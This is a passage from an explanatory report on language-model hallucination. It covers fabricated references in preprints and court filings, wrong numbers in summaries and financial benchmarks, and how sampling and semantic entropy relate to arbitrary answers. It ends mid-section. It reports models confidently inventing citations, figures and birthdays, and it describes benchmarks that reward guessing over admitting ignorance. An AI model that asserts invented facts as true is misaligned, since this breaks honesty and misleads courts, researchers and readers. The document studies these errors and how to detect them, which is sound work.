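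Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and Zhao and colleagues found that such entries with no real publication behind them have increased steeply since 2024. A search for a made-up title may therefore find it. Models also train on many of the papers that cite these made-up works. If a model's output is judged against its training data, as Bang and colleagues propose, a model that repeats a made-up reference it learned from a published paper is not hallucinating. For references, at least, the published record is a better standard than the training data.

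### An audit of 111 million references

Controlled tests show what models produce, but authors may check a model's suggestions before they publish. Zhao and colleagues looked for fabricated references that remain in papers, collecting 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dating from 2020 to 2025. Three of their four collections are preprints, which authors post before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law). The fourth is a ten percent sample of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

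| Collection | Papers | References | Estimated share hallucinated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked whether each work exists by searching for its title in a combined copy of two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. They left out the 18.2 percent of references that had no title. A title matched a database entry if the two differed by no more than three characters, if one formed the beginning or end of the other, or if the differences were small relative to the length of both. They found matches for 95.1 percent of the references they searched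 for.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then removed news articles, government reports and other non-academic items from the remainder and extracted titles again where the software had misread them. After another search of the databases, 1.54 percent were still unmatched. Finally, Zhao and colleagues looked these up in Google Scholar. They accepted a work if Google Scholar had a record of the paper itself, or if at least three other records mentioned it. They set the threshold at three because Google Scholar may list a fabricated reference based only on the one paper that cites it.

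#### Allowing for human error and gaps in the databases

Some references fail to match for ordinary reasons, such as a badly formatted entry or a journal that the databases don't cover. These failures also occurred before ChatGPT, at a fairly steady rate. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not count every unmatched reference as a hallucination. They estimated how far the rate had risen since November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. In slightly simplified notation, the model is:

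U_ijt = α + ε_t + γ_j + η_ijt

U_ijt is 1 if reference i, to a work in venue j and from a paper in month t, is unmatched, and 0 if it is matched. The constant α is the general level of failure, γ_j allows for journals and other venues that are always harder to match, and η_ijt is the remaining error. The term that matters is ε_t, the increase in the chance of a failed match since November 2022. The number of hallucinated references in a month, N_t, is this increase multiplied by the number of references that month, R_t:

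N_t = R_t × ε_t

For 2025, these numbers add up to 146,932 hallucinated references across the four collections. The data stop in August, so the counts for the remaining months come from an exponential curve fitted to the earlier ones. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central. At a rate of 0.27 percent, the sample alone would yield only hundreds of hallucinated references a month, so Zhao and colleagues evidently scaled the sample's count up to the whole archive to reach 8,140.

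They call the total conservative, and it probably is as a measure of hallucinated references in these collections. Their test doesn't count a real title with invented authors, or a fabricated reference that three other records mention. But the projection assumes that growth continued through the autumn, and the method assumes that language models caused the whole rise in unmatched references. To test the second assumption, eight students searched the internet, without AI tools, for 100 unmatched references from each collection. The share they judged non-existent agreed with the statistical estimate in all four collections, although samples of 100 leave a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points either way.

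#### Where the hallucinated references are

The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the cause was the arrival of AI search and research assistants that add citations automatically. This is a guess, because they did not observe which tools the authors had used, but better tools had not stopped the increase by August 2025.

Rates were highest in the social sciences and computer science. Within arXiv, subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more hallucinated references, with a moderate correlation of 0.44. Individual papers followed the same pattern. Papers by single authors and small teams had higher rates than those by large teams.

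Papers with fabricated references tended to have less experienced authors. On arXiv, their last authors had published 62 percent fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers, and on PubMed Central 27 percent fewer. By 2025 the gap had largely closed, because authors on the affected papers had increased their output faster. Newcomers know less of the literature and may be less likely to notice that a title is fabricated.

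The fabricated references are spread too thinly across papers for most of them to have come from a few careless or dishonest people filling entire bibliographies with invented works. The share of arXiv papers with some but no more than a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1. On SSRN the increases were 7.4 and 2.0 points, so heavily affected papers are a larger part of the problem there. Most affected authors seem to have accepted a few false references among many real ones.

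#### How many survive moderation and peer review

arXiv's moderators screen submissions but do not usually check the references. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 submissions that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2 percent of the references in rejected submissions were hallucinated, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators were therefore catching some hallucinated references indirectly, by rejecting papers that had other faults. But they accepted many more papers than they rejected, and an estimated 78.8 percent of the non-existent references still reached the site.

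Journals did not remove many hallucinated references either. Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references, checked their published versions in PubMed Central, and estimated that 85.3 percent of the hallucinated references remained. The estimate excludes preprints that journals rejected, so it measures only how well editors and reviewers correct the papers they publish. Rates were lower in journals with the most highly cited papers and higher in those with the least cited, but they did not vary consistently with citations among the journals in between.

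### Whether a false reference came from a model

Ji and colleagues leave cause out of their definition but require "generated content", so a reference made up by a person is a mistake or a fraud, not a model's hallucination. The High Court's *Ayinde* judgment mentions a barrister who was imprisoned for 12 months for deliberately having a fake authority put before a court. The Bar Standards Board's decision in that case dates from 2008, long before ChatGPT.

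Zhao and colleagues can estimate how many unmatched references come from models without being able to say which ones. They calculate the probability that a given unmatched reference in period t is a hallucination as

p_t = ε_t / (ε_t + u₀)

where u₀ is the share of references that were unmatched just before ChatGPT's release. Suppose that 0.2 percent of references were unmatched then, and that the rate has since risen by 0.4 percentage points. The probability is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 67 percent. An editor who accused every author with an unmatched reference of copying it from a chatbot would be wrong at least a third of the time. The editor could reduce the errors by confirming that the work really doesn't exist, but the author may still have copied the reference from somebody else's bibliography. In that case a model may well have hallucinated it, although the author never used one.

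Even the person responsible for a fabricated reference can find it hard to establish what happened, as the adviser who cited *Horleston* did. The case number belonged to a dispute about equal pay. When the Upper Tribunal asked about it, the adviser blamed human error and denied "unequivocally" that a language model had drafted the argument. The adviser then went through an internet browsing history, found no explanation, and conceded that AI might have created the case. By the hearing, the adviser thought this probable.

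The judges' experiment with Google's AI shows only that the system will supply details about *Horleston* when a question already contains the name, as a model might name a capital for Freedonia. It doesn't show that the system would have come up with *Horleston* unprompted. The mismatched number is better evidence of AI use, since *El Gendi* had one too and so did most of GPT-4o's non-existent papers. But a person can also copy the wrong number, and the barrister who cited *El Gendi* continued to deny having used generative AI.

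Courts can often leave open whether AI produced a false citation. The High Court considers that a lawyer who cites false cases should likely be referred to a regulator, whether the cause was unchecked AI "or otherwise", because lawyers have a duty to check what they cite. Researchers counting hallucinations can't set the cause aside as easily. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached a hundred British cases in October 2026, but that total includes both suspected and confirmed cases.

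The best evidence is a saved copy of the conversation with the model. It can show that the model wrote the reference and what the user had supplied. Without it, a reader can often prove that a reference is false, but can't tell whether the model invented it (an extrinsic hallucination) or miscopied a real one from the user's material (an intrinsic one).

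## How the definition applies to wrong numbers

An evaluator can check a number against a supplied table more easily than a reference against the whole published record. In the basketball example from Ji and colleagues, the table lists 18 wins and 5 losses for the Houston Rockets, but the generated match report gives their record as 18–4. This is an intrinsic hallucination, even though the other figures in the sentence are right, including the final score of 108–96. The claim that Houston had won six of its last seven games is extrinsic, because the table doesn't cover those games. If the report also gave Houston's winning margin as 12 points, the table would entail that number without listing it, because 108 − 96 = 12.

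### Kinds of numeric error

Numbers go wrong in several ways, and the standard definition covers all of them when there is a source. The TechCorp article from Liu and colleagues, with its revenue of $2.1 billion, expected revenue of $2.3 billion and 8 percent fall in the share price, can supply an example of each:

| Claim in a summary | How the number arose | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue was $1.2 billion | Miscopied, with two digits swapped | Intrinsic |
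| Revenue fell 8% short of expectations | The fall in the share price, attached to revenue | Intrinsic |
| Revenue was $2.1 million | Right digits, wrong unit | Intrinsic |
| Revenue fell 9.5% short of expectations | Right inputs, wrong calculation | Intrinsic |
| Revenue fell about 9% short of expectations | Right inputs, right calculation | Faithful |
| Revenue grew 4% over the year | Invented | Extrinsic |

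An evaluator can't always tell how a model arrived at a wrong number. The model may have miscopied the article's revenue figure as "$1.2 billion" or made the number up, but the verdict is the same because the article gives a different figure.

The 9.5 percent needs some working out. TechCorp's revenue was $0.2 billion below expectations, and as a share of the expected revenue this is

(2.3 − 2.1) / 2.3 ≈ 8.7%

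so "about 9 percent" follows from the article, although the article contains neither 9 nor 8.7. Dividing by the actual revenue instead gives

(2.3 − 2.1) / 2.1 ≈ 9.5%

In a summary, the claim that revenue fell 9.5 percent short of expectations is therefore unfaithful. The model read both figures correctly and its only mistake was dividing by the wrong one, but the definition covers arithmetic errors too. The same 9.5 percent would be faithful in a sentence about how far expectations exceeded revenue, so the evaluator has to judge the whole claim, not just the number.

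This example treats the article's figures as exact. If TechCorp rounded them to the nearest $0.1 billion, the true shortfall could be anywhere from about 4 to 13 percent, so the article would neither entail 9 percent nor rule out 9.5. Ignoring the rounding seems sensible, because readers expect a summary's percentages to match the printed figures.

### Numbers taken from the wrong place

When Cao and colleagues labelled the entities in BBC summaries, they counted a number as an intrinsic hallucination if it came from the document but belonged to a different event. *Probing of Quantitative Values in Abstractive Summarization Models* (2022) instead describes quantity hallucinations as values that appear in the summary but not in the input. A check based on that description would wrongly accept "8 percent short" and reject the correct "about 9 percent short", because the article contains the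 first number but not the second.

Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020), in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, give an example from an article about a volcanic eruption in Indonesia. The article mentions that more than a dozen people died when the same volcano erupted in 2014. The summary wrongly attributes at least 11 deaths to the new eruption, a figure that would be correct for 2014. If the article gave no death toll for the new eruption, then, like the "former London mayor", the error is intrinsic if judged by where its material came from but extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' definition.

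Sometimes a summary's only mistake is a preposition. Another article reported that a British tax on insurance premiums would rise from 6 to 9.5 percent, and one summary stated that car insurance premiums would increase "by 9.5%". The number is in the article, but the tax change would add only about 3 percent to a typical bill.

Misplaced numbers are also awkward to count. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, imagine a match report that credits the basketball player Lou Williams with 30 points and 6 rebounds, when those figures belong to Solomon Hill. An annotator could mark two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Thomson and Reiter told annotators to choose the correction that needed the fewest changes, so they would mark the name as an error here and not the numbers.

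### Units and rounding

A rounded number is faithful if the wording allows for rounding. One of the BBC articles reported that a research firm had recorded 1,440 cuts to savings rates in a year. A summary could faithfully say "more than 1,000" but not "more than 1,500". Evaluators who automate the comparison of numbers need a fixed rule, and their rules differ considerably.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) has models fill in numbers missing from company reports, and it treats "$1,230 million" and "USD 1.23 billion" as the same answer. Before comparing two numbers, it rounds both to the coarser of their two precisions, so 9 percent matches 8.7 percent. This rule can be too loose for round numbers. It takes a number's precision from its last non-zero digit, so 10 percent is precise only to the nearest ten and would also match 8.7 percent.

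*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) is much stricter. Its benchmark consists of 500 everyday calculation problems from Omni Calculator, a company that runs online calculators, and an answer has to match every digit that the company's calculator displays. In one problem, the correct balance after 18 months on a $50,000 deposit at 5 percent interest, compounded weekly, is $53,892.27. DeepSeek V3.2 gave a figure $1.82 lower and failed. That is fair for an answer stated to the cent, but "about $53,900" would also fail, even though it is true.

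### Whether a miscalculation is a hallucination

Researchers disagree about whether to call a wrong calculation a hallucination. Alansari and Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*, a set of 827 questions in Arabic, define hallucination as "the generation of an unsupported real-world fact" and use "error" for any other incorrect output. By that definition, a miscalculation seems to be an error. But they tell annotators to base the distinction partly on confidence, so a wrong answer is a hallucination if the model gives it confidently and an error if the model hesitates. The benchmark includes 37 calculation questions, such as how much money a man had if he owed 450 riyals in zakat, the Islamic alms payment. Alansari and Luqman report hallucination rates for these questions, so a confident miscalculation counts as a hallucination.

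Herambourg and colleagues sort wrong answers into eight categories, with one for calculation errors and another for hallucinations, meaning invented data, constants or references. *FinChain* (2025), a benchmark of financial reasoning, also separates computational mistakes from reasoning steps that the input does not support. Among six models tested on the same 200 questions, the share of cases with hallucinations ranged from 0 to 17 percent. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which covers answers to scholarly questions, lists made-up statistics and measurements as a type of hallucination and puts answers with the right general idea but wrong details in a separate category.

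Other researchers count every wrong number. Zhang and colleagues treat a miscalculation from a company's tables as an intrinsic hallucination. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) includes "reasoning hallucination" among nine types in financial question answering. *CIFQA* (2026), which describes a system for answering financial questions, reports an "Arithmetic Hallucination Rate" and defines it as

AHR (%) = 100 − accuracy (%)

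so any answer outside the accepted tolerance is a hallucination, whatever went wrong.

The definition from Liu and colleagues is harder to apply to this error. They reserve "hallucination" for output that implies a wrong picture of the world, and exclude mistakes such as choosing a bad plan on the basis of correct beliefs. Under their formal rule, one false claim is enough, so "9.5 percent short" counts because it is false according to the article. The broader description is less clear, since the model may have had both of TechCorp's revenue figures right and divided by the wrong one. The formal rule is easier to apply because an evaluator can check the claim but can only guess what information the model had when it made the division.

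### Effects on counts and remedies

The ORCA results show how much the choice of definition affects a published hallucination rate. In October 2025, Herambourg and colleagues gave the 500 problems to five models, which got 1,138 of 2,500 answers wrong. They classed 34.7 percent of the errors as rounding or precision problems, 33.4 percent as calculation errors and 0.1 percent, about one answer, as a hallucination. The formula in *CIFQA* would count all the wrong answers, for a hallucination rate of 45.5 percent. The standard definition, with the prompt as the source, would give a rate much closer to 45.5 percent, because the numbers in a fully specified problem determine its answer and a wrong answer contradicts them.

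The figure of 0.1 percent also depends on where the other categories begin. Asked how much a 6-week-old puppy weighing 3 kilograms would weigh as an adult, DeepSeek assumed that a puppy of that age has about a quarter of its adult weight, and arrived at 26 pounds instead of 57. Herambourg and colleagues called this a wrong assumption, a category that accounts for 11.8 percent of the errors. Someone else might call it an invented constant. (The growth formula in Omni's calculator isn't in the prompt either, so a strict evaluator would struggle to mark either answer as faithful.)

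A developer who wants to fix the errors needs to know their causes. The obvious remedy for wrong sums is to have ordinary software do the arithmetic, as the system in *CIFQA* does. That system's error rate was 4.5 percent when one of Meta's Llama models chose what to calculate, but 31.2 percent when a smaller Llama model did. The software did the arithmetic in both cases, so the difference probably comes from the model choosing the wrong figures or formula. For comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an error rate of 16.3 percent on the same questions, and GPT-5.3 had 55.0 percent.

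Improving a model's arithmetic may do nothing to stop it from inventing figures. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) trained one version of Mistral-7B, a small model, on 1,000 examples of financial writing, and another on the same examples plus 500 financial questions and 2,000 calculation exercises. The original model and both trained versions then summarized 240 financial texts. The original model invented sums of money in 5.4 percent of its summaries, the version trained only on financial writing in 82.5 percent, and the version with the added questions and exercises in 90.8 percent. Some invented figures, such as "USD 3.3 billion", appeared repeatedly in summaries of unrelated texts.

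To check whether the amount of training was responsible, Li and Liu trained a fourth version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. Its rate was 64.6 percent, lowered in part because it often got stuck repeating a sentence and had less room to invent anything. They attribute the higher rate to the calculation exercises, but they added the financial questions at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the two. The model is also small and old, so its rates are weak evidence about current models. Still, the model needed to learn to leave out a figure when the text gave none, and the exercises did not teach that.

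An error labeled a "calculation error" may not be an arithmetic mistake. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (2026) examines the published scores from a financial reasoning competition. The third-place entry had 13 calculation errors on one task. In at least 12 of them, the reported value already determined the calculated value, so there was no separate arithmetic to get wrong. The system had either accepted a wrong reported value or followed the wrong procedure. *FinMMDocR* (2025), a test that uses long financial documents with charts and tables, traces only 5 of 100 errors to arithmetic alone. Misreading the document was the most common cause.

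It seems best to keep the broad definition for deciding whether a reader can rely on a number, and to record the cause of an error separately when the evaluator can establish it. An investor can learn very little about whether the percentages in a summary are right from a hallucination rate that excludes miscalculations.

### Early evidence from sport and news

Researchers first counted numeric errors closely in automatic match reports. In 2020, Thomson and Reiter collected 21 basketball reports from three systems, averaging 289 words each, and paid three annotators who knew the sport to mark every mistake. The annotators found 418 mistakes, about 20 per report, and 184 of them were wrong numbers. They checked the reports against what happened, not against the data the system had received. If a system correctly guessed a team's next scheduled game, the guess therefore didn't count as a mistake,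 although it is an extrinsic hallucination under the standard definition.

Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, repeated the exercise on 60 more reports and found 474 number errors. Many were figures the system had copied wrongly, such as a player's points, and many were figures it had to calculate, such as a half-time score, which is the sum of two quarters. The annotators also marked 23 misuses of "double-double", a term for reaching ten or more in exactly two of five statistics. Thomson and Reiter classed these as wrong words, but each is a false claim about numbers, even though it contains no digits.

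Zhao, Cohen and Webber used BBC articles with summaries written by journalists. About 55 percent of the summaries contained a date, sum or other quantity, but fewer than 16 percent of those in the test set contained one that also appeared in the article. Training on these summaries gave a model many examples of adding numbers that were not in the article. The researchers therefore built HERMAN, a program that chooses among a model's candidate summaries. They trained it on correct summaries and on copies in which they had replaced a quantity with another of the same type from the same article, so checking that a number appeared in the article was not enough to tell the two apart.

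In a small trial, three volunteers compared the summaries HERMAN chose with the models' original ones. All three agreed in 19 cases, preferring HERMAN's summary in 12 and the original in 7. In one of the 7, HERMAN had replaced a summary that correctly gave a girl's age as three with one that gave it as six. In 21 cases, at least two volunteers considered both summaries equally unfaithful, so choosing the better candidate often still left a wrong number.

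### Recent measurements in finance and medicine

*FAITH* uses the annual reports of large American companies. Zhang and colleagues removed a number from a sentence and asked models to restore it from the tables and the neighbouring sentences. In a pilot study, financial experts judged that only 300 of 1,124 such numbers, taken from nine companies, could be worked out from this material. Of those 300, 212 needed only a lookup in the table, and 8 needed several steps or three or more different figures. The other 824 would be extrinsic hallucinations if a model had written them from that material alone, although they come from official reports and most are presumably correct.

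The best models of mid-2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were accurate overall but got 10 to 20 percent of the multi-step numbers wrong. Smaller open models scored close to zero on the hardest calculations. The experts found so few such calculations in real reports that an average over all the numbers would mostly reflect how well a model copies numbers.

Medical guidelines are also full of numbers, and small differences can matter. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, wrote 160 questions on four European heart guidelines. GPT-5.4 answered them from memory, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each claim with passages from the guidelines. The researchers reviewed the claims that GPT-4.1-mini rejected, and a practising doctor confirmed which were wrong. After merging repeats,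 they had 59 hallucinations. Of these, 25 were wrong numeric thresholds, such as a shifted cut-off or dose, and only 6 cited a part of the guideline for something it didn't contain. Most of the wrong claims were close to the right ones, which makes them hard to notice.

Masimov and colleagues put 37 rejected claims in a separate class because the claims followed a different version of a guideline. Bang and colleagues similarly exempt outdated answers.

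### Why automatic checkers get numbers wrong

Thomson and Reiter's 2021 paper reports a competition between programs for finding mistakes in basketball reports. On wrong numbers, the entries did as follows:

| Entry | Number errors found | Flagged numbers that were really wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Laval University, with a human annotator | 86% | 88% |
| Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University | 78% | 75% |
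| National Institute of Japanese Literature | 70% | 42% |
| Laval University, software only | 44% | 35% |
| Eurecom | 21% | 33% |

The best program generated true sentences from the game data, picked the ones closest to each sentence in the report, and used a language model to compare them with that sentence. It checked each sentence separately, so it couldn't detect mistakes that depend on the rest of the text.

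Every program missed the same 84 of the 622 mistakes in the test reports. Mistakes in plain numbers made up 33 percent of the total but only 8 percent of those 84. Many of the rest were comparisons. One report had the Nets "out-scoring the Kings 28-28" in the first quarter, where both numbers are right and the verb is wrong. Another 14 were in claims that someone was the "only other" player to reach double figures. To check such a claim, a program has to work out every player's total and identify which players the report has already mentioned.

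Checks that search for a pattern have a similar weakness. A search for currency amounts finds "USD 1.3 billion", but Li and Liu point out that it misses an invented "growth of 11%" and a claim that a company "maintained stable debt levels", which is quantitative but contains no number.

Language models can read such phrases, but they also reject correct claims. Of the 606 rejections in the heart study, counting repeats, only 284 were hallucinations. In 235 cases the claim agreed with the guideline and the checker was wrong. To judge a threshold, the checker has to work out from five short passages whether a number applies to the same patients, uses the same units, and includes the boundary. When Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 repeat the checks, it upheld 234 of the 284 correct rejections, but also 113 of the 235 mistaken ones.

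The checker also accepted some wrong numbers. The doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found that five were wrong. Two of them gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. The sample deliberately included extra doubtful claims, so Masimov and colleagues estimated that about 3 percent of all accepted claims were wrong.

When a system automatically rewrites whatever the checker rejects, a mistaken rejection can also turn a correct claim into a wrong one. This happened to 15 distinct claims in the heart study. After up to three rounds of correction, the final answers contained 49 wrong claims, 17 of which the corrections had introduced.

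## How random sampling produces arbitrary answers, and how they are detected

A model may answer the same question with a wrong number on one run and the right one on the next because of sampling, the random choice of each token. The standard definition applies to one output at a time, so whether that output counts as a hallucination doesn't depend on what a second attempt would produce. To find out whether the answer would change, someone has to ask the question again and compare the answers.

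### Temperature and the random seed

At each step a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software then converts the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, p_i is its probability, and T is the temperature, a number that a developer or user sets. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the logits, so the likeliest token gets more of the probability. A temperature above 1 narrows them. Suppose a model has to give someone's month of birth and only three months are in play:

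| Month | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 99.4% | 65.8% | 50% | 41.5% |
| June | 0.6% | 23.7% | 30% | 32.2% |
| October | 0.01% | 10.5% | 20% | 26.3% |

The random seed determines which month the model gives. It is the starting point for a generator of random-looking numbers between 0 and 1, and the same seed always produces the same series. At temperature 1, the software might write "March" if the next number is below 0.5, "June" if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and "October" if it is higher. A seed that gives 0.42 produces March, and one that gives 0.63 produces June. The seed has nothing to do with the question, but the month it selects affects the rest of the answer. After writing "June", the model adds a day in June, and any explanation that follows will probably fit June too.

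Developers often discard the least likely tokens before sampling. In their 2024 experiments, Farquhar and colleagues kept at most the 50 most likely tokens at each step, then narrowed those to the most likely ones that together made up 90 percent of the probability. At temperature 1, all three months would remain, because March and June together make up only 80 percent.

A temperature near zero makes the answer more consistent but no better supported. The model in the example would write "March" almost every time, even though its logits haven't changed, so someone who repeated the question might mistake March for a well-established fact. Repeating the question is therefore informative only if the temperature is high enough for other answers to appear.

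### Facts that appear rarely in training

A new seed can change the meaning of an answer only if the model spreads its probability over several meanings. For the capital of France, nearly all the probability is on Paris, so a new seed changes at most the wording. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report a case where the meaning did change. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

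Kalai and colleagues prove that such errors would arise even if the training text contained no mistakes. They start from an easier task than writing, which is to classify statements as valid or erroneous. Half of the statements in this task come from the training distribution and are true, and the other half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then show that

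err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

where err is the probability that the model writes an error, err_iiv is the share of statements it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the probability they have in the training distribution. So if a well-calibrated model can't tell true birthdays from false ones, it will write false ones.

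Birthdays are hard because they follow no pattern. Nothing in a person's name predicts the date, so a model has to have seen it. To estimate how many such facts are missing from the training data, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is an estimate of the chance that the next item will be one that has not appeared at all. If many birthdays occur only once in the training text, many others probably don't occur in it. For facts without a pattern, this gives a second bound, which holds with at least 99 percent probability:

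err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here sr is the share of training examples whose fact occurs only once, N is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. Kalai and colleagues summarize the result by saying that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, we should expect a hallucination rate of at least 20 percent on birthdays. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the formula gives about 18 percent in this case, because the two middle terms subtract 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved an earlier version, which did not include questions or refusals, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

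The result applies to base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, on large amounts of text. That stage pushes δ towards zero, because training can easily scale the model's probabilities up or down if that would improve its predictions. The proof explains why a base model gives a range of plausible dates for a person its training text barely mentions. It doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable, because later training can move a model away from calibration, and a program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no errors.

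A model's answers can also vary when the prompt contains the information it needs. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. They class this as an intrinsic hallucination because the word is in the prompt. The task is hard partly because the model receives the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D.

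### Grading that rewards guessing

If a model answered "I don't know" every time it was asked about an obscure birthday, its answers would agree. Developers do train models to do this, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this training. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. On such a test, even a birthday guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than a refusal. A model that always guesses will therefore rank above one that has the same knowledge but sometimes admits ignorance.

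Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions of existing tests. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so the model in the birth-month example, with a 50 percent chance of being right about March, would lose 4 points on average by answering. Ordinary grading corresponds to t = 0. The net score in *AA-Omniscience*, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, corresponds to t = 0.5.

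The argument for this remedy is based on incentives. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different grading rules to see whether they guessed less. Developers plausibly optimize for public leaderboard scores, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### Semantic entropy, step by step

Farquhar and colleagues turned the variation itself into a detector. After quoting the standard definition, they narrow their study to confabulations, by which they mean claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is a question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. A model sometimes gives the correct answer, the protein variant KRAS G12C, and sometimes gives G12D, in response to identical instructions. They exclude errors that a model repeats consistently, such as misconceptions from its training text and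 systematic failures of reasoning. (Whether this is a good way to divide up hallucinations is a separate question.)

A model can express one idea in many ways, so counting different answers is not enough to detect a confabulation. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are three answers with the same meaning. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread across different meanings. Calculating it takes four steps.

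First, the evaluator samples several answers to the same question, changing only the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers at temperature 1. They also sampled one at temperature 0.1 as the model's best attempt and graded that answer for correctness.

Second, a program groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each entails the other. It compares the answers with one another instead of with a source. The question is included with each answer, since "Paris" on its own doesn't entail "The capital of France is Paris". Farquhar and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment.

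Third, the program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group. If x is the question, s an answer and c a group of answers with the same meaning,

P(c | x) = Σ_{s ∈ c} P(s | x)

Long answers have low probabilities simply because they contain many tokens. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used the average log-probability per token instead of the total, and rescaled the groups' probabilities to add up to 1.

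Fourth, the program computes the entropy of the groups:

SE(x) = −Σ_c P(c | x) log P(c | x)

The result is 0 if all the answers have the same meaning, and it rises as the probability spreads more evenly over more meanings.

Some companies don't reveal token probabilities. For their models, Farquhar and colleagues use a discrete version, which replaces P(c | x) with the share of sampled answers in each group. It performed about as well as the full version.

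Suppose a model answers the sotorasib question ten times, in ten different wordings, and six answers mean G12C while four mean G12D. The discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If all ten wordings meant G12C, it would be 0. An entropy that treated each wording as a separate answer would be ln 10, or about 2.30, in both cases:

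| Ten sampled answers | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten wordings, one meaning | 2.30 | 0 |
| Ten wordings, two meanings (6 and 4) | 2.30 | 0.67 |
| Ten wordings, ten meanings | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| One wording, ten times | 0 | 0 |

The score applies to the question as a whole. A score of 0.67 indicates that the model is unreliable about sotorasib, but it doesn't show which of the two answers is wrong, and the six correct responses get the same score as the four incorrect ones. Variation also doesn't always mean error. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that a question can have several equally valid answers. A model asked to name a French city could score high on semantic entropy without making a mistake.

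### The experiments of 2024

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and school arithmetic. They ran each set on six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, for 30 combinations in total. All six models are now long out of date. Some of the sets come with passages that contain the answers, but the models made too few mistakes when they had these passages, so they were withheld and the models answered from memory.

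The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the detector assigns more uncertainty to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for plain entropy over token sequences. A method that prompts the model with a list of its own answers and a question about whether the main one is true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal states scored 0.687. The classifier also did worse on kinds of questions it had not been trained on, whereas semantic entropy needs no training.

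These scores measure how well the method predicts wrong answers of every kind, including consistent errors, which it can't detect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard them as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. They also conclude from the method's success that confabulations were one of the main kinds of error for these models. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because AUROC doesn't measure what share of the wrong answers varied between samples.

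#### Claims in biographies

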